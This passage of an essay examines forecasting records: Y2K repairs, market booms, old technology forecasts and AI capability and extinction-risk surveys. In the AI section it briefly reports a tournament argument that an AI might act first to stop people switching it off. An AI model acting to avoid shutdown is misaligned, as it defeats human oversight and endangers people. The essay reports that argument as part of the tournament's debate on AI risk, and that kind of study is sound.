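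In 1999 such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1940 by subtracting 40 from 99, and correctly get 59. In 2000 it would subtract 40 from 0 and get minus 40. It might then print a nonsensical age, fail to pay a pension, or stop running.

The most thorough repair was to store all four digits, which meant changing old records and every program that read them. A cheaper method, called windowing, made programs treat 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. That only postpones the problem until 2030. It also causes confusion if another program uses 50 as the cutoff, because the first program reads 40 as 1940 and the second reads it as 2040. Some organisations turned their computers' clocks back instead.

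People worried most that failures might spread. If power stations stopped, telephones and banks would soon stop too. The New York Review of Books estimated that around 50 billion microchips were built into medical devices, factory controls and other equipment, and many were almost impossible to check. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of such chips would fail, which would have been at least a billion. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Robert Bennett, the senator who chaired the committee, as saying in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession. Some people stored water and tinned food.

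According to the committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. These figures are rough, partly because organisations counted costs differently. Some of the money paid for new computers that organisations would soon have bought anyway.

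In January 2000, people reported hundreds of faults. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly, paid some bills late, and some credit card companies charged customers twice. A spy satellite system worked poorly for a time, emergency telephone lines failed in several places, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Technicians fixed most faults quickly, and the committee found no serious disruption anywhere.

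### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

The committee concluded that the spending was necessary. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's preparations, went further and said that the world as people knew it would have ended if work had stopped in early 1998. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the problem, argued that the government had not wasted its money, because private companies had also paid for repairs and their boards would not have let them squander hundreds of millions of dollars (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000).

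The economist John Quiggin had doubted the danger before 2000. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems but thinks most of the money was wasted. Italy is one of his main examples. Its official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British private-sector body advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. These countries had no serious failures, and neither did the many small American businesses and schools that had done little to prepare.

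Quiggin also points out that failures should have begun before January 2000. Many organisations start their financial year in the spring or summer, so their accounting systems had to handle the year 2000 during 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero.

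His estimate is reasonable, but the evidence does not rule out a few serious failures. If the true expectation had been six critical failures in 2000 and three in 1999, the chance of seeing none in 1999 would still have been 5 percent, assuming failures were independent. Seeing none would have been practically impossible if thousands had been expected. But nobody could tell from accounting systems whether power stations would keep working, and organisations had repaired some of their systems by 1999.

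The committee admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use the diagnostic software and experience of those that had started early. Multinational companies repaired their foreign operations and put pressure on local suppliers. Many organisations turned clocks back, switched to manual operation, or kept extra staff on duty. Some failures also went unreported. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described faults in many of them. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

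Quiggin replies that shared software can't explain why so little went wrong if engineers really had to check huge numbers of devices one by one, and that if countries could safely copy others' repairs, Australia should have done so too. This is a good argument against Australia's spending but a weaker one against America's, because somebody had to develop the repairs first. Sharing repairs works best for programs that many customers buy from one supplier, and worst for programs that a company wrote for itself decades ago. Organisations may hide a billing error out of embarrassment, but they could hardly hide a national power cut.

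Horn's argument about private companies is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a full repair costs $10 million, and without it there is a 1 percent chance of a failure that would cost $100 million. The expected loss is only $1 million, so the repair isn't worth the money. But if a manager decides against it and the system fails, he may lose his job and his company may be sued, while nobody will blame him for spending too much. Quiggin thinks this imbalance explains much of the spending, especially in English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily.

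The date fault was real, and in surveys before the end of 1999 more than 70 percent of American companies said they had already had Y2K problems, nearly all of which the public never noticed. Large organisations with old payroll and billing systems probably needed to repair them. The forecasts of general collapse were almost certainly wrong, because countries that prepared little suffered far less than those forecasts implied. Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion was needed, because neither government evaluated its programme properly. Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that, twenty-five years later, hardly anyone had changed their mind.

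### Judging a warning that people acted on

The economist W. Brian Arthur made fun of the dispute in Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000). In his parable, set just before the year 1000, a rumour spreads in Hamelin that the new century will bring rats. The town hires rat preventers, no rats appear, and the angry city fathers complain that they paid a fortune for nothing.

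A disaster may not happen because prevention worked or because the warning was wrong. How much its absence shows depends on how effective the prevention was. Suppose that, before the date, someone gives even odds that a warning is right. If it is right, disaster is certain unless precautions prevent it. If it is wrong, there will be no disaster. The table shows how likely they should think it is that the warning was right after no disaster happens.

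| Chance that the precautions would prevent a real disaster | Probability that the warning was right, after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|
| 0% (nobody acted) | 0% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 49% |

A quiet outcome is strong evidence against a warning if the precautions were poor, but almost no evidence if they were very good. So a quiet January in Italy is stronger evidence against the year 2000 warnings than one in America, provided that Italy really did little to prepare and depended on computers to a similar degree. Any warning that people heed, whether about an epidemic or AI, is hard to judge afterwards for the same reason.

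A precaution can also be sensible when the warning turns out to be wrong. The physician Harvey Fineberg, quoted by Scientific American, compares preparing for pandemics with buying fire insurance, which nobody regrets just because their house didn't burn down. The comparison works less well for the year 2000 fault. Insurers know roughly how many houses burn each year, so they can calculate a fair price, but nobody had seen a worldwide computer failure of this kind. Insurance also doesn't prevent fires, so fires among insured houses can still be counted, whereas repairs remove the evidence of what would have happened without them.

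An organisation could still have gathered evidence to separate the two explanations by keeping an unrepaired copy of its system on an isolated computer, moving the clock forward, and recording which errors would have stopped its work and which would only have printed a wrong date. Tests of individual devices settled part of the question. By late 1999 they implied that about 0.001 percent of embedded chips would fail, two or three thousand times fewer than experts had projected a year earlier. Such tests give less evidence of how failures might spread from one organisation to another, though the US Navy did rehearse the date change with a whole battle group.

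Governments could also have compared similar organisations that did and did not make repairs. If 40 of 500 unrepaired firms could not trade in January, compared with 2 of 500 repaired firms, the repairs would have been worthwhile for many of them. If the figures had been 3 and 2, most of the work would have been unnecessary. The comparison would have been fair only if both groups relied equally on computers and researchers recorded which "unrepaired" firms were using a supplier's corrected software.

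Forecasters can make their forecasts easier to judge later by saying in advance what they expect both with and without action. In 2014 a British government review warned that drug resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. If the toll turns out to be 2 million, some people will credit the warning and others will call it a false alarm. The 2014 figure was always contested, and Naghavi and colleagues forecast about 1.9 million attributable deaths in 2050 even without special improvement in care or drugs. They also published separate forecasts for better care and for new drugs, so people in 2050 will be able to check what governments did and compare the toll with the matching forecast.

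## How often such claims fail in finance and in technology

To show that new-era claims fail more often in finance than in technology, we would have to count the forgotten claims in both fields as well as famous ones such as Fisher's plateau, cheap nuclear electricity and the year 2000 bug. No study seems to have done this directly, but economists have counted what happened after share prices soared, and other researchers have checked the accuracy of old technology forecasts.

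### Industries whose shares doubled

Eugene Fama, who gave the efficient-market hypothesis its empirical form, dislikes the word "bubble" because he doubts that a steep rise in prices predicts a steep fall. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this in *Bubbles for Fama*. They sorted American companies into 48 industries and looked for every case between 1928 and 2012 in which an industry's shares returned at least 100 percent in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a good return over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. They counted a crash if the shares then fell at least 40 percent from any point in the next two years.

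The study found 40 run-ups in American industries, 21 of which ended in a crash, and 107 in other countries, 53 of which ended in a crash. Crashes were much less likely in an ordinary two-year period, with a chance of 14 percent for an American industry and 24 percent for a foreign one. Steeper run-ups were followed by crashes more often.

| Minimum rise over two years | American run-ups | Share that crashed | Foreign run-ups | Share that crashed |
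|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Anyone who wants a failure rate for American booms can therefore have 20 percent or 80 percent, depending on what he calls a boom.

Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after a 100 percent run-up, the 21 industries that crashed lost 42 percent on average and the other 19 gained 46 percent, so the average return across all 40 was almost exactly zero. Health-care shares doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65 percent a year for another three years. Even the industries that crashed first rose by a further 30 percent on average, so a trader who bet against them immediately would have lost money before the crash.

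Some of the 40 run-ups also belong to the same boom, so they are not independent cases. Eight of the 21 crashes come from two booms, those of the late 1920s and the late 1990s, because computer hardware, software, electronic equipment and measuring equipment each count as an industry. Greenwood and colleagues adjust their standard errors for run-ups in the same year.

### Countries whose markets doubled

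Crashes look much rarer in *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann 2015), which uses yearly figures for 41 national stock markets between 1900 and 2014. The data include several markets that wars or revolutions had closed, since leaving those out would make booms look safer than they were. A market doubled within a calendar year in 72 cases. Only three of these had halved a year later (Argentina after 1976, Austria after 1923 and Poland after 1993). Five years after the boom, 11 of the 72 (15 percent) were below half their boom level, and 19 (26 percent) had doubled again.

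Over all five-year periods, whether or not a boom came first, markets halved 6 percent of the time and doubled 26 percent of the time. So the risk of a collapse was more than twice as high after a boom, while the chance of another doubling was about the same. Goetzmann found a similar result for markets that had doubled over three years, a definition he chose to include the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s. Of 451 such cases, 10 percent had halved five years later and 22 percent had doubled. In another revision of the paper, he gives 17 percent instead of 15 as the share of one-year booms followed by a halving.

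Part of the gap between Goetzmann's 15 percent and the 53 percent for American industries is real, because a whole country's market is usually steadier than one industry. The rest comes from the studies' different definitions of a crash. If an index doubles from 100 to 200, climbs to 260 and then drops to 156, the industry study counts a crash because the index has fallen 40 percent from its peak. Under Goetzmann's rule, it would have to fall below 100.

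Goetzmann's five-year count also leaves out markets that crashed and then at least partly recovered within the five years, though such crashes matter to investors who borrowed to buy. Portugal's market doubled in 1980, fell to 29 percent of its boom level by 1983, and was back at 78 percent in 1985, so he does not count it as a crash. His list gives year-end levels for all 72 markets, and 18 of them (25 percent) ended at least one of the five years below half their boom level.

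Neither study recorded what anyone claimed. Coal shares doubled before June 2008 because commodity prices were rising, and few buyers can have believed that coal had entered a new era. Germany's market doubled in 1949, when the country was recovering from the war. People can also announce a new era without any industry's shares doubling. Reinhart and Rogoff's records of defaults and banking crises also leave out what people claimed.

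### Marking old technology forecasts

Researchers who review technology forecasts do start with claims. The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, which ran from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that came true, through "Okay" and "Not Yet" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average rating was "Okay" or better, and about 45 of the 100 passed. The panel gave its highest ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and business computers, and its lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

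Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the 100 estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 5 or 10 of the forecasts to fail, whereas about 55 did. As support, he cites a second list in the book, of 25 less likely innovations, which Kahn and Wiener thought worth an even bet, "give or take a factor of five". That corresponds to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so they must have put the first 100 above 83 percent. He concludes that they were hugely overconfident, but warns that the score is hard to interpret because many of the forecasts were ambiguous and nobody knows how obvious each one would have seemed to experts in 1967.

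Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions that Americans made in that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts did no better than non-experts, and predictions that things would stay the same did no better than predictions of change. Rejecting every claim that "this time is different" in technology is also a way of forecasting, and on this evidence it would have been no more accurate. The essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes forecasters as generally too optimistic, but cites wireless telephones and computers as technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors and promoters.

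Wise also found that people were worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself. Nuclear reactors worked, for example, but they did not make electricity too cheap to meter.

More recent forecasters appear to have done much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1. A forecast scored 1 if anyone in the world had built and qualified a working system, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 forecasts scored at least 0.5. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeat the 0.76 figure as grounds for NATO to use such forecasts.

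These marks are probably generous. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess, and they counted a weapon as a success even if no army ever bought it. They also did not count the important technologies that all five works missed, which they call perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. However, they were strict in marking a statement that something might be possible, given enough progress in research, as a plain prediction. Kott and Perconti also ran the laboratory and its science programme at the time, and concluded that such forecasts are useful for managing research.

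Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and coworkers, which found that about 38 percent of technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, and only 14 percent of those for longer periods. The results differ largely because the studies treat dates differently. Fye's group required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 that a weapon would appear in 2020 would pass if the weapon appeared between 2014 and 2026. If it appeared in 2008, the forecast would fail, but Kott and Perconti would give it full marks.

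Very few reviews have a baseline. One that does, also cited by Kott and Perconti, covers forecasts made in 1981 about 18 possible developments in mental health care. The forecasters predicted that nine would happen and nine would not, and thirty years later they had been right about 13. Coin tosses would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about 5 percent of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, though less than their 72 percent accuracy suggests.

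### How often technology really jumps

Reviews of forecasts show how often people were right, but a sceptic also wants to know how often long-running trends break. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has looked for such breaks in technology. It measures a jump by the number of years the old trend would have taken to make the same progress. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention raised it by 240, that would be a jump of 120 years.

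*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 trends and reported ten events that had clearly added more than a century of progress at once. The atomic bomb made such a jump in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends and found at least one substantial jump, meaning ten years of progress or more, in 20 of them. Smaller jumps are common in some fields. For example, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships made eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years of progress from 1637 to 1876.

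The researchers mostly picked trends that looked likely to contain a jump, so the proportion among technologies in general is lower than 20 in 38. AI Impacts calls its result a loose upper bound. The count does show that old trends sometimes break. But it doesn't show how far to trust people who announce a break, because the researchers started from the events and not from the announcements. If ten announced breaks had happened, the failure rate would be a third with 15 announcements and 98 percent with 500.

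### Which field does worse

Put side by side, the counts do not show that finance has the worse record.

| Source | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues, American industries | Shares fall 40 percent within two years | 53% |
| Goetzmann, markets that doubled in a year | Market stands below half its boom level five years later | 15% |
| Albright | Panel does not think the innovation had arrived by 2000 | about 55% |
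| Kott and Perconti | Scientists give the forecast less than half marks | 19% |
| Fye and coworkers, forecasts more than ten years ahead | Event falls outside the range of dates allowed | 86% |

Failure rates range from 15 to 53 percent in finance and from 19 to 86 percent in technology. The evidence doesn't show which field has the higher rate, even though technology's figures look worse. Within each field, the choice of method changes the rate by far more than any likely difference between the fields.

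Failure rates in finance and technology are hard to compare, partly because they count failures of different claims. Suppose that eight of ten new technologies work as forecast, but the shares of the companies behind seven of the ten crash. A reviewer of technology forecasts would report a failure rate of 20 percent, and an economist studying the shares would report 70 percent. The internet worked, but the shares of many internet companies crashed, so only the economist would count it as a failure.

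The failure rates also depend on the time limits. A longer window gives shares more time to crash and late technologies more time to arrive. The industry study, as its authors point out, would not count a boom spotted in 1996 as a crash if prices held until 2000. Some of the innovations that Albright's panel marked "Not Yet" in 2002 may have arrived since. If researchers extended every deadline by twenty years, the failure rate would therefore rise in finance and fall in technology, and finance might well have the higher rate.

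People's impressions of the record are even less reliable because, as with the booms before banking crises, they hear mostly about booms that ended badly. If 20 of 50 booms crashed and became famous while the other 30 were forgotten, people would think booms always crash, though only 40 percent did. Goetzmann makes this argument about journalists who recalled past crashes during the 2008 crisis, and Greenwood and his co-authors say that historical accounts typically focus on bubbles that burst.

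In technology the distortion may run the other way, since histories tend to leave out inventions that came to nothing. Suppose that 20 of 50 technology claims also failed, but that people remember all 30 successes and only 5 of the failures. Technology would then have a remembered failure rate of 5 in 35, or 14 percent, while finance would have a reputation for failing every time, even though both had failed equally often. Some technological failures are famous too, such as commuting by helicopter, so nobody can say how large the distortion is. It could account for the whole impression that finance is worse.

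### Testing whether feedback is the cause

Even a firm ranking of the two fields by failure rate would not show that feedback explains the difference. Overconfidence, vague claims and long horizons could produce failures in either field, and the technology reviews contain evidence for all three. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident about innovations that no trader could have prevented. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a summary of the study by Fye's group, reports that only two of nine forecast features had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones.

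The counts contain two hints of feedback. In the industry study, companies were more likely to issue new shares during run-ups that crashed than during run-ups that didn't. The new shares may have helped push prices down, as in the internet boom. Sales growth, by contrast, did not help identify which American run-ups would crash. But overexcited buyers would produce the same pattern without feedback. They would pay too much, companies would take advantage by issuing shares, and the price would collapse when buyers realized they had overpaid.

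The other hint is that feedback may help forecasts come true. About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications succeeded, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and armour. Albright suggests that falling costs bring in more users and contributors, whose work keeps costs falling. This loop drove progress in computer chips. However, computing already had smooth trends in 1967, which would make it easier to forecast even without this loop, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap "far from obvious".

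None of these reviews were designed to test feedback. McLean and Pontiff came closer when they compared stock-return patterns before and after publication, but they studied trading profits, and later researchers dispute how much publication mattered.

A proper test would need claims collected before anyone looked at how they turned out. Researchers could draw them at random from newspapers, company reports and brokers' notes, pairing each claim about what a technology would do with one about the returns on related shares, made in the same year and with the same deadline. This would keep the time horizon the same and reduce differences in enthusiasm. To deal with vague claims, people who did not know the outcomes would define success for each one, and other people would then judge the outcomes.

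The pairs would show whether claims about shares fail more often, but not why. To isolate the effect of feedback, the researchers would also need some private forecasts, in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. The table gives invented failure rates for such a study.

| | Kept private | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about share returns | 45% | 60% |
| Claims about technical performance | 40% | 42% |

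Overconfidence would raise the failure rate of private and published forecasts alike, while feedback from publication would make the two rates differ. Here, published forecasts fail more often than private ones by 15 percentage points for shares and 2 for technology. If publication helped technical forecasts come true, as it may have done for Moore's, the published ones would fail less often than the private ones.

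Companies choose which forecasts to publish, and they may choose the most exciting ones, which are also the most likely to fail. A forecasting firm could avoid this by publishing a random half of its forecasts immediately and the rest after their deadlines.

The study would also need about 1,800 claims, 450 in each of the four groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 13-point difference between the two effects in the table at the 5 percent significance level. That assumes the claims are independent. Claims from the same boom are not, so the study would need even more. The American stock market had only 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012.

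## Forecasts of AI capability and of AI catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts on particular threats. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, also includes forecasts for earlier dates and for a lesser catastrophe.

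| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The participants spent months exchanging arguments in teams, and the gap remained. Sceptics argued that an AI would struggle to kill people in remote places, that humans would defend themselves, and that forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. Others replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted, that an AI might act first to stop people from switching it off, and that it might need to succeed only once. The sceptics' argument from the poor record of AI forecasts has the same form as the doubter's argument from financial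 history, but uses a different reference class.

The disagreement was only partly about when advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can replace human labour cheaply. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, still six times as high. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the threats.

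The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-range questions it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of extinction risk was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts. But that group of experts had only five people, and the superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting one another.

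The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. "Slow" means that AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. These figures don't show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022, because the institute asked different people a different question.

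In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62 percent. Superforecasters in 2022 therefore expected AI to do serious harm, but mostly doubted that the harm would reach the scale of a world war or worse.

### How capability forecasts have turned out

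Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
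| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts. The experts gave the four actual results 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Because the results had one main cause, the fast improvement of language models, the odds favouring the experts over the superforecasters are probably closer to between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent.

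Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Both groups were also far too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the participants did not underestimate new technology in general, and a reader can't correct their forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

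The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term fears to trust. It found almost no correlation between the two.

Some of the surprise about AI came from the tests themselves. Sarma and colleagues point out that once developers aim at a public test, scores on it can rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. But when researchers removed one of the answer options from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57 percent of the time, which suggests that some of the questions were in its training data. This doesn't explain the Olympiad results, because the organisers set new problems every year.

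Forecasts for a single year have done better. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, judges the median forecast basically right on tests of AI research engineering and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on tests of computer use and software repair. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, apparently in part because some forecasters had not extended the existing trend.

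Forecasts for several years ahead still look too cautious. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected AI to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already solved 33 percent of one group of those problems.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by the length of task a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. In April 2026 the best system could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent reliability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model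 at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also expected 8-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the task length at 80 percent reliability doubles about every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow from 3.1 hours to 8 hours in less than six months.

The trend may not last, and METR can no longer measure it well. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports that Mythos completes half of tasks lasting at least 16 hours, and that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few long tasks.

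AI systems have become better at forecasting faster than expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a test of real-world forecasting by 2028. By July, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI systems had probably matched skilled humans on that test. Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that one earlier model had almost copied the betting-market prices it was shown, with a correlation of 0.994. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a result similar to the institute's from a separate contest, in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, a gap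 that could easily be chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how the question describes it. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median year for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, even though machines that could do every task better could presumably do every job. In the institute's 2026 panel, the median expert thought AGI was 80 percent likely to arrive before 2100 and, if it did, would probably arrive by 2050, which implies a chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

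### Promises that failed without a market

Forecasters in the 2020s often underestimated AI, but its early promoters expected far too much. In July 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a learning program by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After about fifty attempts, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

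A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights after each mistake. Suppose the perceptron must detect whether exactly one of two lights is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. It must output yes when either light is on alone, so *a* and *b* must both exceed *t*. It must output no when both lights are off, so *t* can't be below zero. But then *a* + *b* is more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron also outputs yes when both lights are on, however long it is trained.

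Marvin Minsky (not the economist) and Seymour Papert published proofs of such limits in 1969. Adding layers between the input and the answer removes these limits, but researchers had no widely known way to train multilayer networks until the 1980s. Today's language models descend from those networks. They can talk and write, and many can interpret pictures, so part of the Navy's list came true more than sixty years later.

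Herbert Simon had shown that an election forecaster could allow for voters' reactions to the forecast, but his own forecast about AI was wrong. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

In the early 1970s the British government's research council, which funded AI research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. His 1973 report concluded that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He stressed that programs that worked on small problems failed on large ones because the number of possibilities grew exponentially. A program with ten choices at each step must check a million sequences to look six steps ahead and a trillion to look twelve ahead.

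Britain then cut its support for AI research to a few universities. The cuts made slow progress there more likely, so Lighthill's pessimism may have been slightly self-fulfilling. But computers in 1973 were so weak that more funding probably would not have produced anything like today's systems.

Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, in which Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Such predictions failed because people extrapolated too far from an early success, as lenders did before 2007, not because anyone traded on them.

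Promoters still make this mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published on an anonymous website, grades the loudest public claims about AI. Four of the five claims it had settled by September 2026 had failed, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and would write 90 percent of code by 2025. Five claims chosen for their loudness are a poor sample, and a failed forecast can still be close. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, though this is the company's own figure and covers only its own programmers.

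The accuracy of AI forecasts therefore depends on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting. Enthusiasts with something to sell have promised too much too early, while panels of careful forecasters have recently underestimated AI test scores. Claims about radiologists' jobs or the whole workforce concern a technology's effects, which Wise found harder to predict than the technology itself.

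### How forecasts attract money

Sarma and his co-authors think that forecasts help shape what they predict. Besides attracting money and talent, optimistic forecasts may persuade governments to act, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They also see a benefit, since a shared timetable could help people coordinate safety research, regulation and data-centre construction. Their argument is plausible, but they don't measure the effect, and language models drafted most of their text under human direction.

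Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, tries to identify when such feedback is strong in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public probability. In his model, a situation is reflexive if changing the published probability alone, with the underlying causes and chance held fixed, changes the outcome. He expects the effect to be strongest when the number is public, lasting and credible, and when people have to guess what others will do. He admits that the evidence on elections is mixed, and that donors, journalists and party leaders respond to such numbers much more than voters do.

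AI forecasts meet most of these conditions. A few dozen executives, investors and officials make the largest decisions about AI, and each has to guess how fast the others will move, much like chipmakers deciding when to launch a new generation of chips.

Suppose an AI system would need 1,000 times as much computation as today's largest training run, and chips deliver 40 percent more computation per dollar each year. If nobody believes forecasts of such a system and spending stays flat, reaching the target takes about 20 years. If investors believe the forecasts and double their spending every year, computation grows 2.8-fold a year and reaching the target takes less than seven years, so their belief brings the date forward by about 14 years.

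But by then spending has grown about 100-fold, for example from $1 billion to $100 billion. If the system needs a million times as much computation, the same growth would take more than 13 years and end with a training run costing about $11 trillion, a large part of the yearly output of the United States. Developers would run out of money before then, and progress would slow to the 40 percent a year that chips provide. If the method can't work at any scale, just as a single-layer perceptron can't solve the problem of the two lights, more spending won't help.

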